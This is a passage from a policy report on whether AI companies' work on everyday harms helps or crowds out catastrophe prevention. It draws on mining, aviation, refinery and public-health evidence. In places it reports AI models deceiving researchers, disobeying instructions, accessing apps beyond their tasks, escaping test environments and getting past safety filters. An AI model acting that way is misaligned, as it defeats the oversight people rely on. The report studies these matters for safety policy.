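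Suppose a mine has a 3 in 1,000 chance of a death next year. With an odds ratio of 1.02 per near miss, ten more near misses would correspond to a chance of about 3.7 in 1,000. That difference could help a regulator decide which of several thousand mines to inspect first, but it would be of little use in predicting whether someone will die at a particular mine.

The results don't support a fixed ratio. From the unadjusted figures, Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 near misses carry as much weight as one disabling injury. Because odds ratios multiply, the number should be about 25, or about 16 with the adjusted figures.

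How the researchers defined severity also changed the result. In the unadjusted figures, injuries that led to lost workdays were weaker warnings than injuries that didn't, the reverse of what a neat triangle would predict. Yorio and Moore then grouped the mines by total workdays lost to injuries. After adjustment for hours worked, mines that lost more than 100 days had 2.69 times the odds of a death the next year as mines that lost none. Mines that lost 17 to 100 days had 1.75 times the odds, and mines that lost 16 or fewer were no different from those that lost none.

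This looks much more like Heinrich's triangle. But the researchers tried various groupings and kept the ones that separated the mines most clearly, so the pattern is partly a result of that selection. The total also mixes severity with frequency, because a hundred lost days could come from one broken leg or from fifty sprains.

Neither study tests whether small and fatal accidents have the same causes. The earlier sample suggests that some do, since about 75% of its near misses were falls of rock from a roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone. Yorio and colleagues also cite research by Linda Bellamy on 23,000 serious incidents, which found that minor accidents give useful information about major ones only within the same category of hazard. If AI is similar, a thousand scam messages give much less warning about pathogens than one user getting past a filter on dangerous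 biology.

The mining studies also provide little evidence about disasters, because they treat every year in which a mine had one or more deaths as the same outcome. The 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 people, counts as much as a single death. In the later sample, 392 of the 413 fatal years involved only one death. If near misses predicted single deaths well but explosions poorly, the results would look almost the same as if they predicted both well.

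Other industries sometimes show the reverse pattern, with fewer injuries accompanying more deaths. Yorio and colleagues cite construction studies in which pushing an already low injury count toward zero was associated with more deaths, perhaps because workers under pressure to report good numbers hid problems. Another study found that American states with fewer nonfatal injuries tended to have higher death rates. Underreporting could explain this too, since an employer can conceal a sprained back much more easily than a death.

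### Airlines with more incidents had fewer deaths

The best-known contrary figures come from aviation. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett of MIT and Alexander Wang compared major American airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. They calculated the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die on each airline, then correlated this risk with how often the airline had less serious events. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one falls perfectly as the other rises.

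| Events counted | Correlation with passenger death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Airlines with more minor trouble had slightly lower death rates. Barnett (1997), in *World Aviation Safety Data*, pointed out that removing the minor events made the measure worse, when it ought to have improved it. A comparison over a longer period gives the same impression. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents on American domestic flights doubled, while the risk of death fell by two-thirds.

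Fatal crashes are too rare to rank airlines reliably, so the record doesn't show that incidents make airlines safer. The large domestic carriers had only 15 fatal accidents in 44.7 million flights between 1987 and 1996. USAir had more than half of the total loss, measured by the share of passengers killed in each accident. But Barnett and Wang calculated that even if all the carriers had been equally safe, there was an 11% chance that one of them would do that badly. In the previous decade, USAir's death rate had been about a fifth of the other carriers' rate.

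Suppose two airlines each make 5 million flights in a decade. One has a fatal accident every 3 million flights on average, and the other has one twice as often. The more dangerous airline has about a 30% chance of finishing the decade with no more fatal accidents than the safer one. Even a perfect warning sign would correlate poorly with a record this noisy. With ten airlines, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to meet the usual standard of statistical significance, and all four of Barnett and Wang's correlations fall well short.

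The mining studies had far more deaths and thousands of mines to compare, so they could detect small effects. Their warning signs were also more closely related to the deaths. Most of the miners' near misses involved falling rock, which kills miners, while airline incidents include many kinds of events, some with little connection to crashes. Mines may also vary more in safety than airlines do, since a gravel pit and a deep coal mine have much less in common than two large airlines.

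AI companies are in the same position as the airlines or a worse one, since only a few developers make the most capable models and there have been no catastrophes to correlate anything with. Barnett and Wang objected to using incident counts to measure how safe an airline is, but they still thought that safety professionals should learn whatever they could from every incident.

### The explosion at Texas City

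On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, notes that the refinery's rate of recordable injuries, the measure BP watched most closely, was a third of the industry average. The official rate excludes deaths, and it improved so much in 2004 that BP paid the whole workforce an extra bonus, although three people died at the refinery that year.

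BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases, which gave the company "a false sense of confidence."

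Hopkins, a sociologist, explains the mistake by distinguishing two kinds of safety. *Personal safety* concerns hazards such as falls, vehicle accidents and electric shocks, which usually hurt one worker at a time. *Process safety* concerns the escape of flammable or toxic material from equipment, which can kill many people at once. Most injuries come from personal hazards, so an injury rate mostly measures how well a company prevents those. Hopkins points out that nobody in aviation would judge flight safety by how often an airline's employees miss work because of injuries.

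BP had a better warning sign in the number of times that material escaped from the refinery's equipment, which rose 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. But nobody's pay depended on that number. Cost cutting determined half of most workers' bonuses, and safety, measured by injuries, determined only a tenth. Senior managers' individual contracts covered injuries and vehicle accidents but not process safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that employees will neglect tasks their employer can't measure, but BP measured these releases and didn't reward employees for reducing them.

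Texas City is strong evidence that false reassurance happens, but weaker evidence that preventing small injuries took resources from preventing explosions. Given the bonuses, cost cutting probably did more to reduce those resources. The Baker Panel did find that headquarters had overloaded refinery staff with well-meant initiatives, which may have harmed process safety. The panel had too little information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money for safety, and it was not asked to find the cause of the explosion. Like other case studies of disasters, its report can't show how often such mistakes happen.

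The distinction applies fairly well to AI. Counts of blocked scams and complaints about bad advice are like an injury rate. The equivalent of a gas leak is the failure of a safeguard against catastrophe, such as a user getting a usable answer that the biological filter should have blocked, even if that user is just a curious student.

Hopkins recommends counting events as close to the disaster as possible, and using earlier, more common events only when the later ones are too rare to give a meaningful rate. For the biological filter, a company could count how often real users get past it. If that almost never happens, the company could instead measure the share of testers' attacks that succeed. The weakest measure would be whether the company completed its scheduled tests, because staff can meet a target for the number of tests by making each one shorter. Hopkins warns that managers can do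 this with a clear conscience, whereas understating a failure rate takes some dishonesty.

### When near misses teach and when they reassure

A near miss shows both that something went wrong and that nothing terrible happened, and people often remember the good outcome. The risk researchers Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied how American airlines responded to near misses between 1990 and 2007. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed*, they found that airlines learned from a near miss if it belonged to a recognized category that had caused accidents before. Airlines failed to learn from other near misses, which can even make people complacent by making a risky practice look successful.

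One of the researchers' examples is Southwest Airlines Flight 1455. In March 2000, its pilots approached the runway at Burbank, California, too steeply and too fast. The plane broke through a metal fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. Pilots had made this kind of approach before without trouble, and each safe landing made the next attempt seem more reasonable.

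Near misses are also hard to compare fairly. In one month, monitoring equipment recorded 21 occasions at Atlanta's airport when aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision, and five at Memphis. But Atlanta had 253,360 encounters between aircraft, against 16,433 in Memphis, so the rate per encounter was almost four times as high in Memphis. Even the rate doesn't show which airport is more dangerous. Madsen and colleagues ask whether frequent close encounters mean that controllers are risking a collision or that they are good at handling aircraft at close range.

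Reporting also depends on how worried people are. Yorio and colleagues found that after a mine had a fatal accident, its reports of near misses rose by 67% the following year, although its injuries did not increase significantly. This was probably because workers and managers had become more willing to report falling rock, not because rock was falling much more often. An AI company that starts to take near misses seriously should also expect more reports at first. If a manager punishes the increase, people will soon report fewer near misses and the company will learn less about them.

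Near misses of the kind airlines learned from least are more common in AI, because many possible AI disasters have never happened. Engineers recognize a roof fall as a danger, but if a model gets out of its test environment and does no harm, they may disagree about whether it was a software bug, an impressive demonstration or an early sign of loss of control.

### What AI incident reports collect

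The AI Incident Database, a public website launched in 2020, accepts reports from anyone. It covers near harms as well as harms, with no minimum size for incidents and no deadline for reporting them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar public monitor that gathers news stories automatically and distinguishes incidents, which did harm, from hazards, which plausibly could have. Both formally include near misses, but they rely heavily on the press, which hears about a chatbot's bad advice far more often than about a failed safeguard inside a laboratory.

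Legal reporting duties extend to events inside companies, but they cover fewer kinds of event. The table compares three of these duties. California's terms come from SB 53 and from summaries by the California State Assembly, the National Law Review and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). New York's come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the EU's come from its AI Act (2024).

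| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Whether near misses count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Access to or theft of a model's weights, or loss of control, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | Only deception by a model |
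| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents, for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours | The state | Probably few, if New York reads the term as California does |
| EU, AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities | No |

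The EU's AI Act covers the most frequent harms. For example, a hiring system that unlawfully rejects disabled applicants could qualify as a serious incident even if nobody is in physical danger. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. But the definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, so a dangerous failure that somebody stops in time does not count.

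California's exception for deception applies only when a model deceives its developer outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, and only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law leaves out some serious near misses. The theft of a frontier model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, would not by itself count as a critical safety incident if it had not yet hurt anyone. Neither would the chikungunya requests that Anthropic blocked in May 2026.

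A California report can also be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. That is enough to alert an official, but an engineer at another company would probably need more detail to fix the same weakness. Large developers also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Those summaries could describe near misses that the incident rules don't cover.

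The California Legislature's *SB 53* keeps the reports confidential by exempting them from public records requests. Members of the public can file reports through the same state website as developers. Secrecy may make companies more candid, particularly if they fear that a plaintiff would use a report against them. But competitors don't learn from one another's incidents the way airlines can when investigators publish their findings.

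### What 2026 has shown so far

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to begin publishing anonymous annual summaries in January 2027, and it does not require anyone to publish a count of reports before then. The public therefore learns about the law's first year mostly from other sources.

Those sources describe many near misses. California Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, cites several apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons, and AI agents that worked alone or together to defeat companies' security measures. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. SB 53 did not require companies to report these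 events unless someone was injured or a model deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

This is fairly good evidence that a rule limited to severe events misses early signals. State officials apparently agree, since the governor's November recommendations include expanding incident reporting and letting the state order an emergency shutdown. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, likewise says California needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. It also treats triage, or deciding which reports need attention first, as one of the state's main choices in carrying out the law.

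### How broad a reporting rule should be

Broader reporting rules make triage harder. Suppose a broad rule brings in 200,000 reports a year, of which 20 are early signs of a catastrophe. A screening program flags 95% of those 20 and 2% of the rest, leaving officials about 4,000 reports to read, including 19 of the early signs. At half an hour each, reading them takes 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. If the program flags 20% of the ordinary reports instead, the work takes ten people.

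So if the screening is good, a broad reporting rule need not cause important reports to be missed. But the screening program would probably be worst at recognizing new kinds of danger, because nobody could have trained it on examples of them. Delay is also a problem, because someone might need to respond within hours to a report of an AI agent spreading through outside computers.

The mining rules suggest a compromise. American mines must report specific events, such as roof falls, gas explosions and hoist failures, whether or not anyone is injured, but they don't have to report every mishap that hurts nobody. This produced 22,140 near-miss reports in Yorio and Moore's 13 years of data, or about 1,700 a year for the whole industry, which a small staff could read.

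An equivalent list for AI might include any theft of a frontier model's weights, any case of a model leaving its test environment without permission, any failed attempt to shut a model down, and any case of a real user getting past a biological weapons filter and receiving detailed help. Individual scams would stay off the list unless the scammer's method also defeated such a filter. This list would follow Bellamy's finding that warnings are most useful within the same category of hazard. It would also put more AI near misses into recognized categories, which is one of the conditions under which airlines learned from theirs.

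Any list will omit dangers that nobody has thought of. California's reporting website could partly make up for this if officials accepted warnings that fit no category. An engineer who saw a model do something strange could then report the behavior without first showing that it met a legal definition.

Regulators would also need to know how much companies use and test their models. If reported escapes from test environments doubled in a year while the number of tests grew tenfold, escapes per test would have fallen sharply. If the number of tests stayed the same, either the models would have become harder to contain or people would have become more willing to report escapes, as they did at the mines after a death.

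## What AI companies' safety frameworks, staffing and spending show

Unlike reports of incidents a company failed to prevent, its policies, job assignments and spending show what it was trying to prevent. Work on frequent harms would build or crowd out defenses against rare catastrophes mostly inside the companies, so their records should be the best evidence, but they publish only a small part of them. The safety frameworks mainly show how companies plan for catastrophes and where they separate that planning from work on frequent harms. Decisions about releases, computing power and staff give more direct evidence of whether work on frequent harms builds or crowds out defenses against catastrophes.

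### Where three companies draw the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, all cover a short list of extreme dangers. Each company covers other harms in separate policies.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
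| Dangers on the list | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | "Severe" harm, with a lower tier for "significant" harm from some dangers |
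| Manipulation | Removed in April 2025 | Not listed | Added in September 2025, as exploratory |
| Everyday harms | Other policies and tests | Usage Policy and research on societal impacts | Google's wider responsibility practices |

The cutoffs differ a lot. An attack that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under California's SB 53 but would fall short of OpenAI's "severe harm" and far short of Anthropic's examples. Anthropic handles the legal definition in a separate compliance document. Google added its lower tier in April 2026 to catch less extreme risks sooner, but so far the tier covers only weapons and models that might evade oversight, not cyberattacks or manipulation.

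A company can put serious work into protecting against a danger that isn't on its list. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, yet the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 are strict enough to block many harmless requests. The lists are therefore a poor guide to how much work a company does on any one danger, though they better indicate which dangers can formally hold up a release.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and DeepMind added it

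OpenAI's original 2023 framework tracked persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do. In 2024 the company rated its o1 model a medium risk in this category and released it. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category. To be tracked, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents the revision as a sharper focus on "the specific risks that matter most." The company said it would handle persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on their use for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

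Some experts praised the revision's clearer risk categories, while others were worried, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had previously said that it would not release a model above medium risk, so a high score for persuasion could have stopped a launch. Such a score could no longer do so, at least under the revised framework.

Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, which they said built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. A DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In one design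 that Google DeepMind (2026) later described, researchers record people's attitudes, randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI or to a model with either more or less explicit steering, and then measure their attitudes again.

Research on how chatbots sway ordinary people is a fairly good example of work on frequent harms that also builds defenses against rare catastrophes. It is useful for preventing everyday manipulation, and DeepMind also uses it to decide when a model might be dangerous on a large scale. But a test is only part of a defense, and Google says its threshold for that danger may change substantially.

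Google and OpenAI may agree about manipulation more than their lists of dangers suggest. Google notes in its framework that manipulation would cause harm more slowly than some other threats and that society could defend itself, and gives this as a reason not to require costlier security. Under OpenAI's criteria, slow and reversible harm is a reason to leave a danger off the list.

### What a separate list protects and what it leaves out

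A separate list protects work that would otherwise lose resources to other projects. A biosecurity team may have no incidents to show its managers, but it can point to a rule that bars a model from launching without certain safeguards. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with this effect. To meet its own standard for chemical and biological risks, the company developed increasingly accurate filters, including Constitutional Classifiers. If the same policy also covered rude answers and bad tax advice, many more teams could block a launch, and managers would probably start granting exceptions.

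The harms most likely to have no team responsible for them are small in each case, slow and very common. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot with a billion users contributes to one additional death a year for every million users. Those 1,000 deaths a year would come from 1,000 separate conversations, so they would not count as a single incident under California law. They also wouldn't happen instantly. A team that handles distressed users might treat each death as an individual failure, while the catastrophe team would consider the whole problem outside its responsibilities. Someone has to add up the cases, but none of the three frameworks clearly assigns that job.

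### What OpenAI's text guarantees

A rule that can delay a launch is worth less if the chief executive can ignore it. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines what the framework requires people to do. It uses affordance theory, which studies how strongly an object pushes people toward or away from an action. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate prevents it. The paper classifies OpenAI's provisions on a similar scale, from those that allow an action to those that demand it.

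They then compared OpenAI's framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts AI risks into 24 categories. The framework doesn't require evaluation in any category. It requests some evaluation in three and some research in three more, and only permits evaluation in the remaining 18, which include scams, toxic content and overreliance on AI. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive can reject its recommendations or decide without the group. The board can review and reverse those decisions.

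The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system. OpenAI would have to confirm the release, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. Coggins and colleagues see this provision as support for the view that companies will race to the bottom without regulation. The conditions do limit OpenAI, although it decides for itself whether it has met them.

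Their count is weak evidence of how much OpenAI does to prevent frequent harms. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that the company tested its o3 and o4-mini models for disallowed content, hallucinations and bias, all outside the framework. But these everyday categories lack safeguard guidelines like those for the tracked dangers. Their criticism that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped lead the board committee that oversees his safety decisions was out of date, because he had left the committee in September 2024.

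They also stress that the framework is only a PDF file, which is true of any voluntary policy. California's SB 53 has since changed this somewhat by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under the law. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included internal practices that go beyond the law. Those additional practices would be the easiest for a company to drop when money is short.

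### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. The February 2026 revision separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are stricter, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow them alone.

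Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for instance, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic added that if it paused while less careful developers continued, the world might end up less safe.

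None of these reasons concerns frequent harms, and Anthropic did not say that fighting spam had used up the money or staff needed for stricter safeguards. If anything displaced the earlier promise, it was competition with other developers. The revised policy adds public safety goals, a report on catastrophic risks every three to six months, and outside review of those reports in some circumstances.

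An earlier revision contains better evidence about how crowding out works. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of testing every three months. In October 2024, the company extended the interval to six months because the old schedule had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing." It also disclosed that one round had finished three days late and that the delay had improved the quality of the testing. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this result when a deadline is easy to check and thoroughness is not. But both kinds of testing were part of preventing catastrophes, so the example supports the mechanism without showing that scam filters or complaints trigger it.

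### From a flattering chatbot to a shelved agent

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they proposed. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. The updated model did well on the usual tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update anyway.

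OpenAI then changed its release rules. It said it would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the numerical results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions. A frequent harm thus led to a general rule that could also stop a model with much more dangerous faults.

Sixteen months later, on September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI had expected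 the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, so shelving it probably had a commercial cost. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

No known document links the two decisions. But deception was on the 2025 list of faults that could block a launch and was among the faults reported in 2026, which fits the idea that a lesson from flattery led to a defense against loss of control. The forum analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes this idea a little more plausible. It points out that only strong hacking ability triggers the framework's safeguards against misalignment, so only another rule could stop a deceptive model that was bad at hacking.

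But OpenAI had other reasons to worry about deception by then. It had spent part of 2025 studying covert actions with Apollo Research, and customers would be unlikely to pay for an agent that opened their apps without permission. OpenAI might have shelved Astra even if GPT-4o had not been sycophantic. A record showing which rule led to the decision would be much stronger evidence than the order of events.

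### The computing power promised to Superalignment

OpenAI also reportedly broke a well-known promise about AI safety spending. In July 2023, the company formed a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on the problem over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips.

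This is good evidence that something displaced work on catastrophes. Leike blamed commercial work, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He was a party to the dispute, but Kahn's sources also described a team that couldn't get the chips it asked for. Neither Leike nor Kahn blamed content filters or other everyday safety work, so the episode is not evidence that work on frequent harms crowded out work on catastrophes.

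Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the reserved chips would have become a smaller share of its total as it added more. If it had reserved a fifth of the chips it had in July 2023 and its total had doubled every year, the reserved chips would be a fifth of a sixteenth of the total after four years, or 1.25%.

In August 2024, Altman described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company." That could be much more computing power, but it covers many more activities. If four fifths of it went to filters and monitoring for everyday misuse, research on controlling very capable AI would receive 4% of the company's computing power, and OpenAI could still say it had met the commitment. A broad safety budget therefore makes crowding out easier to hide. OpenAI has not published a breakdown showing whether this happened.

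### Teenagers' safety and mental health

Lawsuits gave OpenAI a strong reason to put more people on everyday safety. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. Seven more lawsuits over harm to users followed in November. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September, worked on software to estimate users' ages, and in October set up a council of eight outside experts on well-being. It also said more than 170 mental health experts had helped it improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress.

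These efforts took staff time, but OpenAI hasn't published how many employees it assigned to them or what those employees had been doing before. A clinician who advises on conversations about suicide would not otherwise have been testing a pathogen filter. The engineers who built the age estimates might otherwise have been working on either a pathogen filter or shopping features.

Competition for senior attention is easier to see. When Altman advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, he mentioned both models' effect on mental health and their growing ability to find security flaws. If one executive handles both, time spent on the first leaves less for the second. But that executive might also notice a connection between them that two separate managers would miss.

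OpenAI kept working on catastrophic risks during this period. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with high cyber capability under the Preparedness Framework, which meant applying stronger safeguards. This is evidence that the work was not completely displaced. It may still have been delayed, since nobody outside the company knows when those safeguards would have been ready without the lawsuits.

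### Grades for current harms and existential safety

Comparing companies would help if enough of them disclosed what they do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade companies in several areas. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI received grades in the C range for current harms and Ds for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that might threaten humanity. The other five companies (xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba) received lower grades for current harms and failed existential safety.

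So the same three companies led in both areas. If the two kinds of safety were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 56, since that is how many ways there are to choose three companies out of eight. The overlap is some evidence against severe crowding out, because a company that sacrificed one kind of safety for the other would tend to do well in only one area.

This is much weaker evidence that mitigations for frequent harms build defenses against rare catastrophes. The three leaders have more money than some of the others, a longer history of safety research and more published documents for the experts to read, any of which could have raised their grades in both areas. The same experts graded both areas, so a good impression in one may have influenced the grade in the other. The three leaders also have identical grades for existential safety, so their grades can't show whether the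 company that handles current harms best is also better prepared for catastrophes. Eight companies are too few to separate the effects of wealth, caution and openness.

Tracking the same companies over several years would be more informative, both here and in tests of their filters. But the institute would have to keep its questions and grading standards the same, which is difficult in a field that changes this quickly.

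### Low risk because the models can't do it

A company's safety record can be good because its defenses work or because its models cannot yet do much damage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to tell which applied to Anthropic in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

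They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If the risk is low because of what the models can't do, each more capable model weakens the reason for confidence. Anthropic claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) that experience with earlier models makes severe, hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This argument is reasonable when a new model closely resembles the old ones, but it could become false reassurance, because years of experience with a model that couldn't cause a disaster reveal little about one that could. Anthropic lists possible sudden changes in capabilities and tendencies among the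 limitations of its analysis.

METR has reached mixed conclusions about another danger, AI that speeds up AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion on this risk. In November, with much more access to private data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The reviews don't measure whether work on frequent harms helped or hindered the company's defenses, but they show that outside reviewers who see a company's private evidence can disagree with its account in ways that readers of the public version could not.

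### What the companies don't publish

Frameworks record what a company intends to do, which can be far from what it does, as the Superalignment pledge shows. Companies sometimes report their own failures, as Anthropic did when it admitted that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. But a company chooses which failures to report, and it may be more willing to disclose a late test than a manager's decision to move staff off biosecurity.

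Outside reviews reduce this problem but don't remove it. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments, keeping all its conclusions. For the November review, Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether it had done so. These terms are better, but the reviewers still examined one company's risks, not how it divides its money.

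None of the three companies publishes how it splits its safety budget between frequent harms and rare catastrophes. Even if they did, the figures would depend heavily on how they divided the cost of shared systems. Suppose a monitoring system costs $10 million a year and checks a million suspected scams and a thousand suspicious biology requests. Biology's share would be about $10,000 if the company divided the cost by number of checks, but $5 million if it divided the cost equally between the two purposes.

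Records of how companies reassign staff and allocate computing power would be harder to distort. A company could report each quarter how many safety staff changed projects, which projects they left, and how long it took to approve requests for computing power.

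## Case histories from public health and biosecurity

Governments have long faced a choice like the one AI companies face, of how to divide effort between frequent harms and rare catastrophes, and they publish more of their records. Health ministries fight diseases that return every year and also prepare for epidemics that may not come for decades. Their experience includes evidence on how routine work affects emergency preparedness, which is this report's main question, and some on the reverse.

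### Seasonal influenza programs and the 2009 pandemic

The closest thing to a direct test comes from the 2009 influenza pandemic. The World Health Organization (WHO) offered donated vaccine to 97 countries, most of them poor. To get it, a country had to request it, sign an agreement and submit a plan for distributing it. *Does having a seasonal influenza program facilitate pandemic preparedness?* (Porter, Goldin and colleagues, 2019) examines whether countries that already had seasonal influenza vaccine in their national immunization schedules moved faster. Twenty-three of the 97 did have it in their schedules. In all, 83 countries submitted a plan and 77 received vaccine.

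Countries with a seasonal program had a hazard ratio of 1.9 for submitting a plan and 2.4 for receiving vaccine. A hazard ratio of 1.9 means that, among countries that had not yet submitted a plan, those with a program submitted at 1.9 times the rate of those without one. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.1 to 3.7 for plans and 1.4 to 4.1 for vaccine.

A large hazard ratio can go with a small final difference between groups. Suppose that among countries with no seasonal program, 5% of those still without a plan submit one each week, and that having a program multiplies this rate by 1.9. After ten weeks, 40% of the countries without a program and 62% of those with one have submitted plans. After forty weeks, the figures are 87% and 98%, because the slower countries have nearly caught up. The real results look similar. Eventually 87% of countries with a program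 received vaccine, against 77% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Speed still matters in a pandemic, but WHO had no vaccine to send in this one until more than seven months after declaring it. Every donated dose arrived after the first peak of disease. Countries used 83% of the vaccine that arrived in the earliest period and only 48% of what arrived after the pandemic had ended. Porter and colleagues did not have the data to tell whether seasonal programs led to more vaccinations, let alone fewer deaths.

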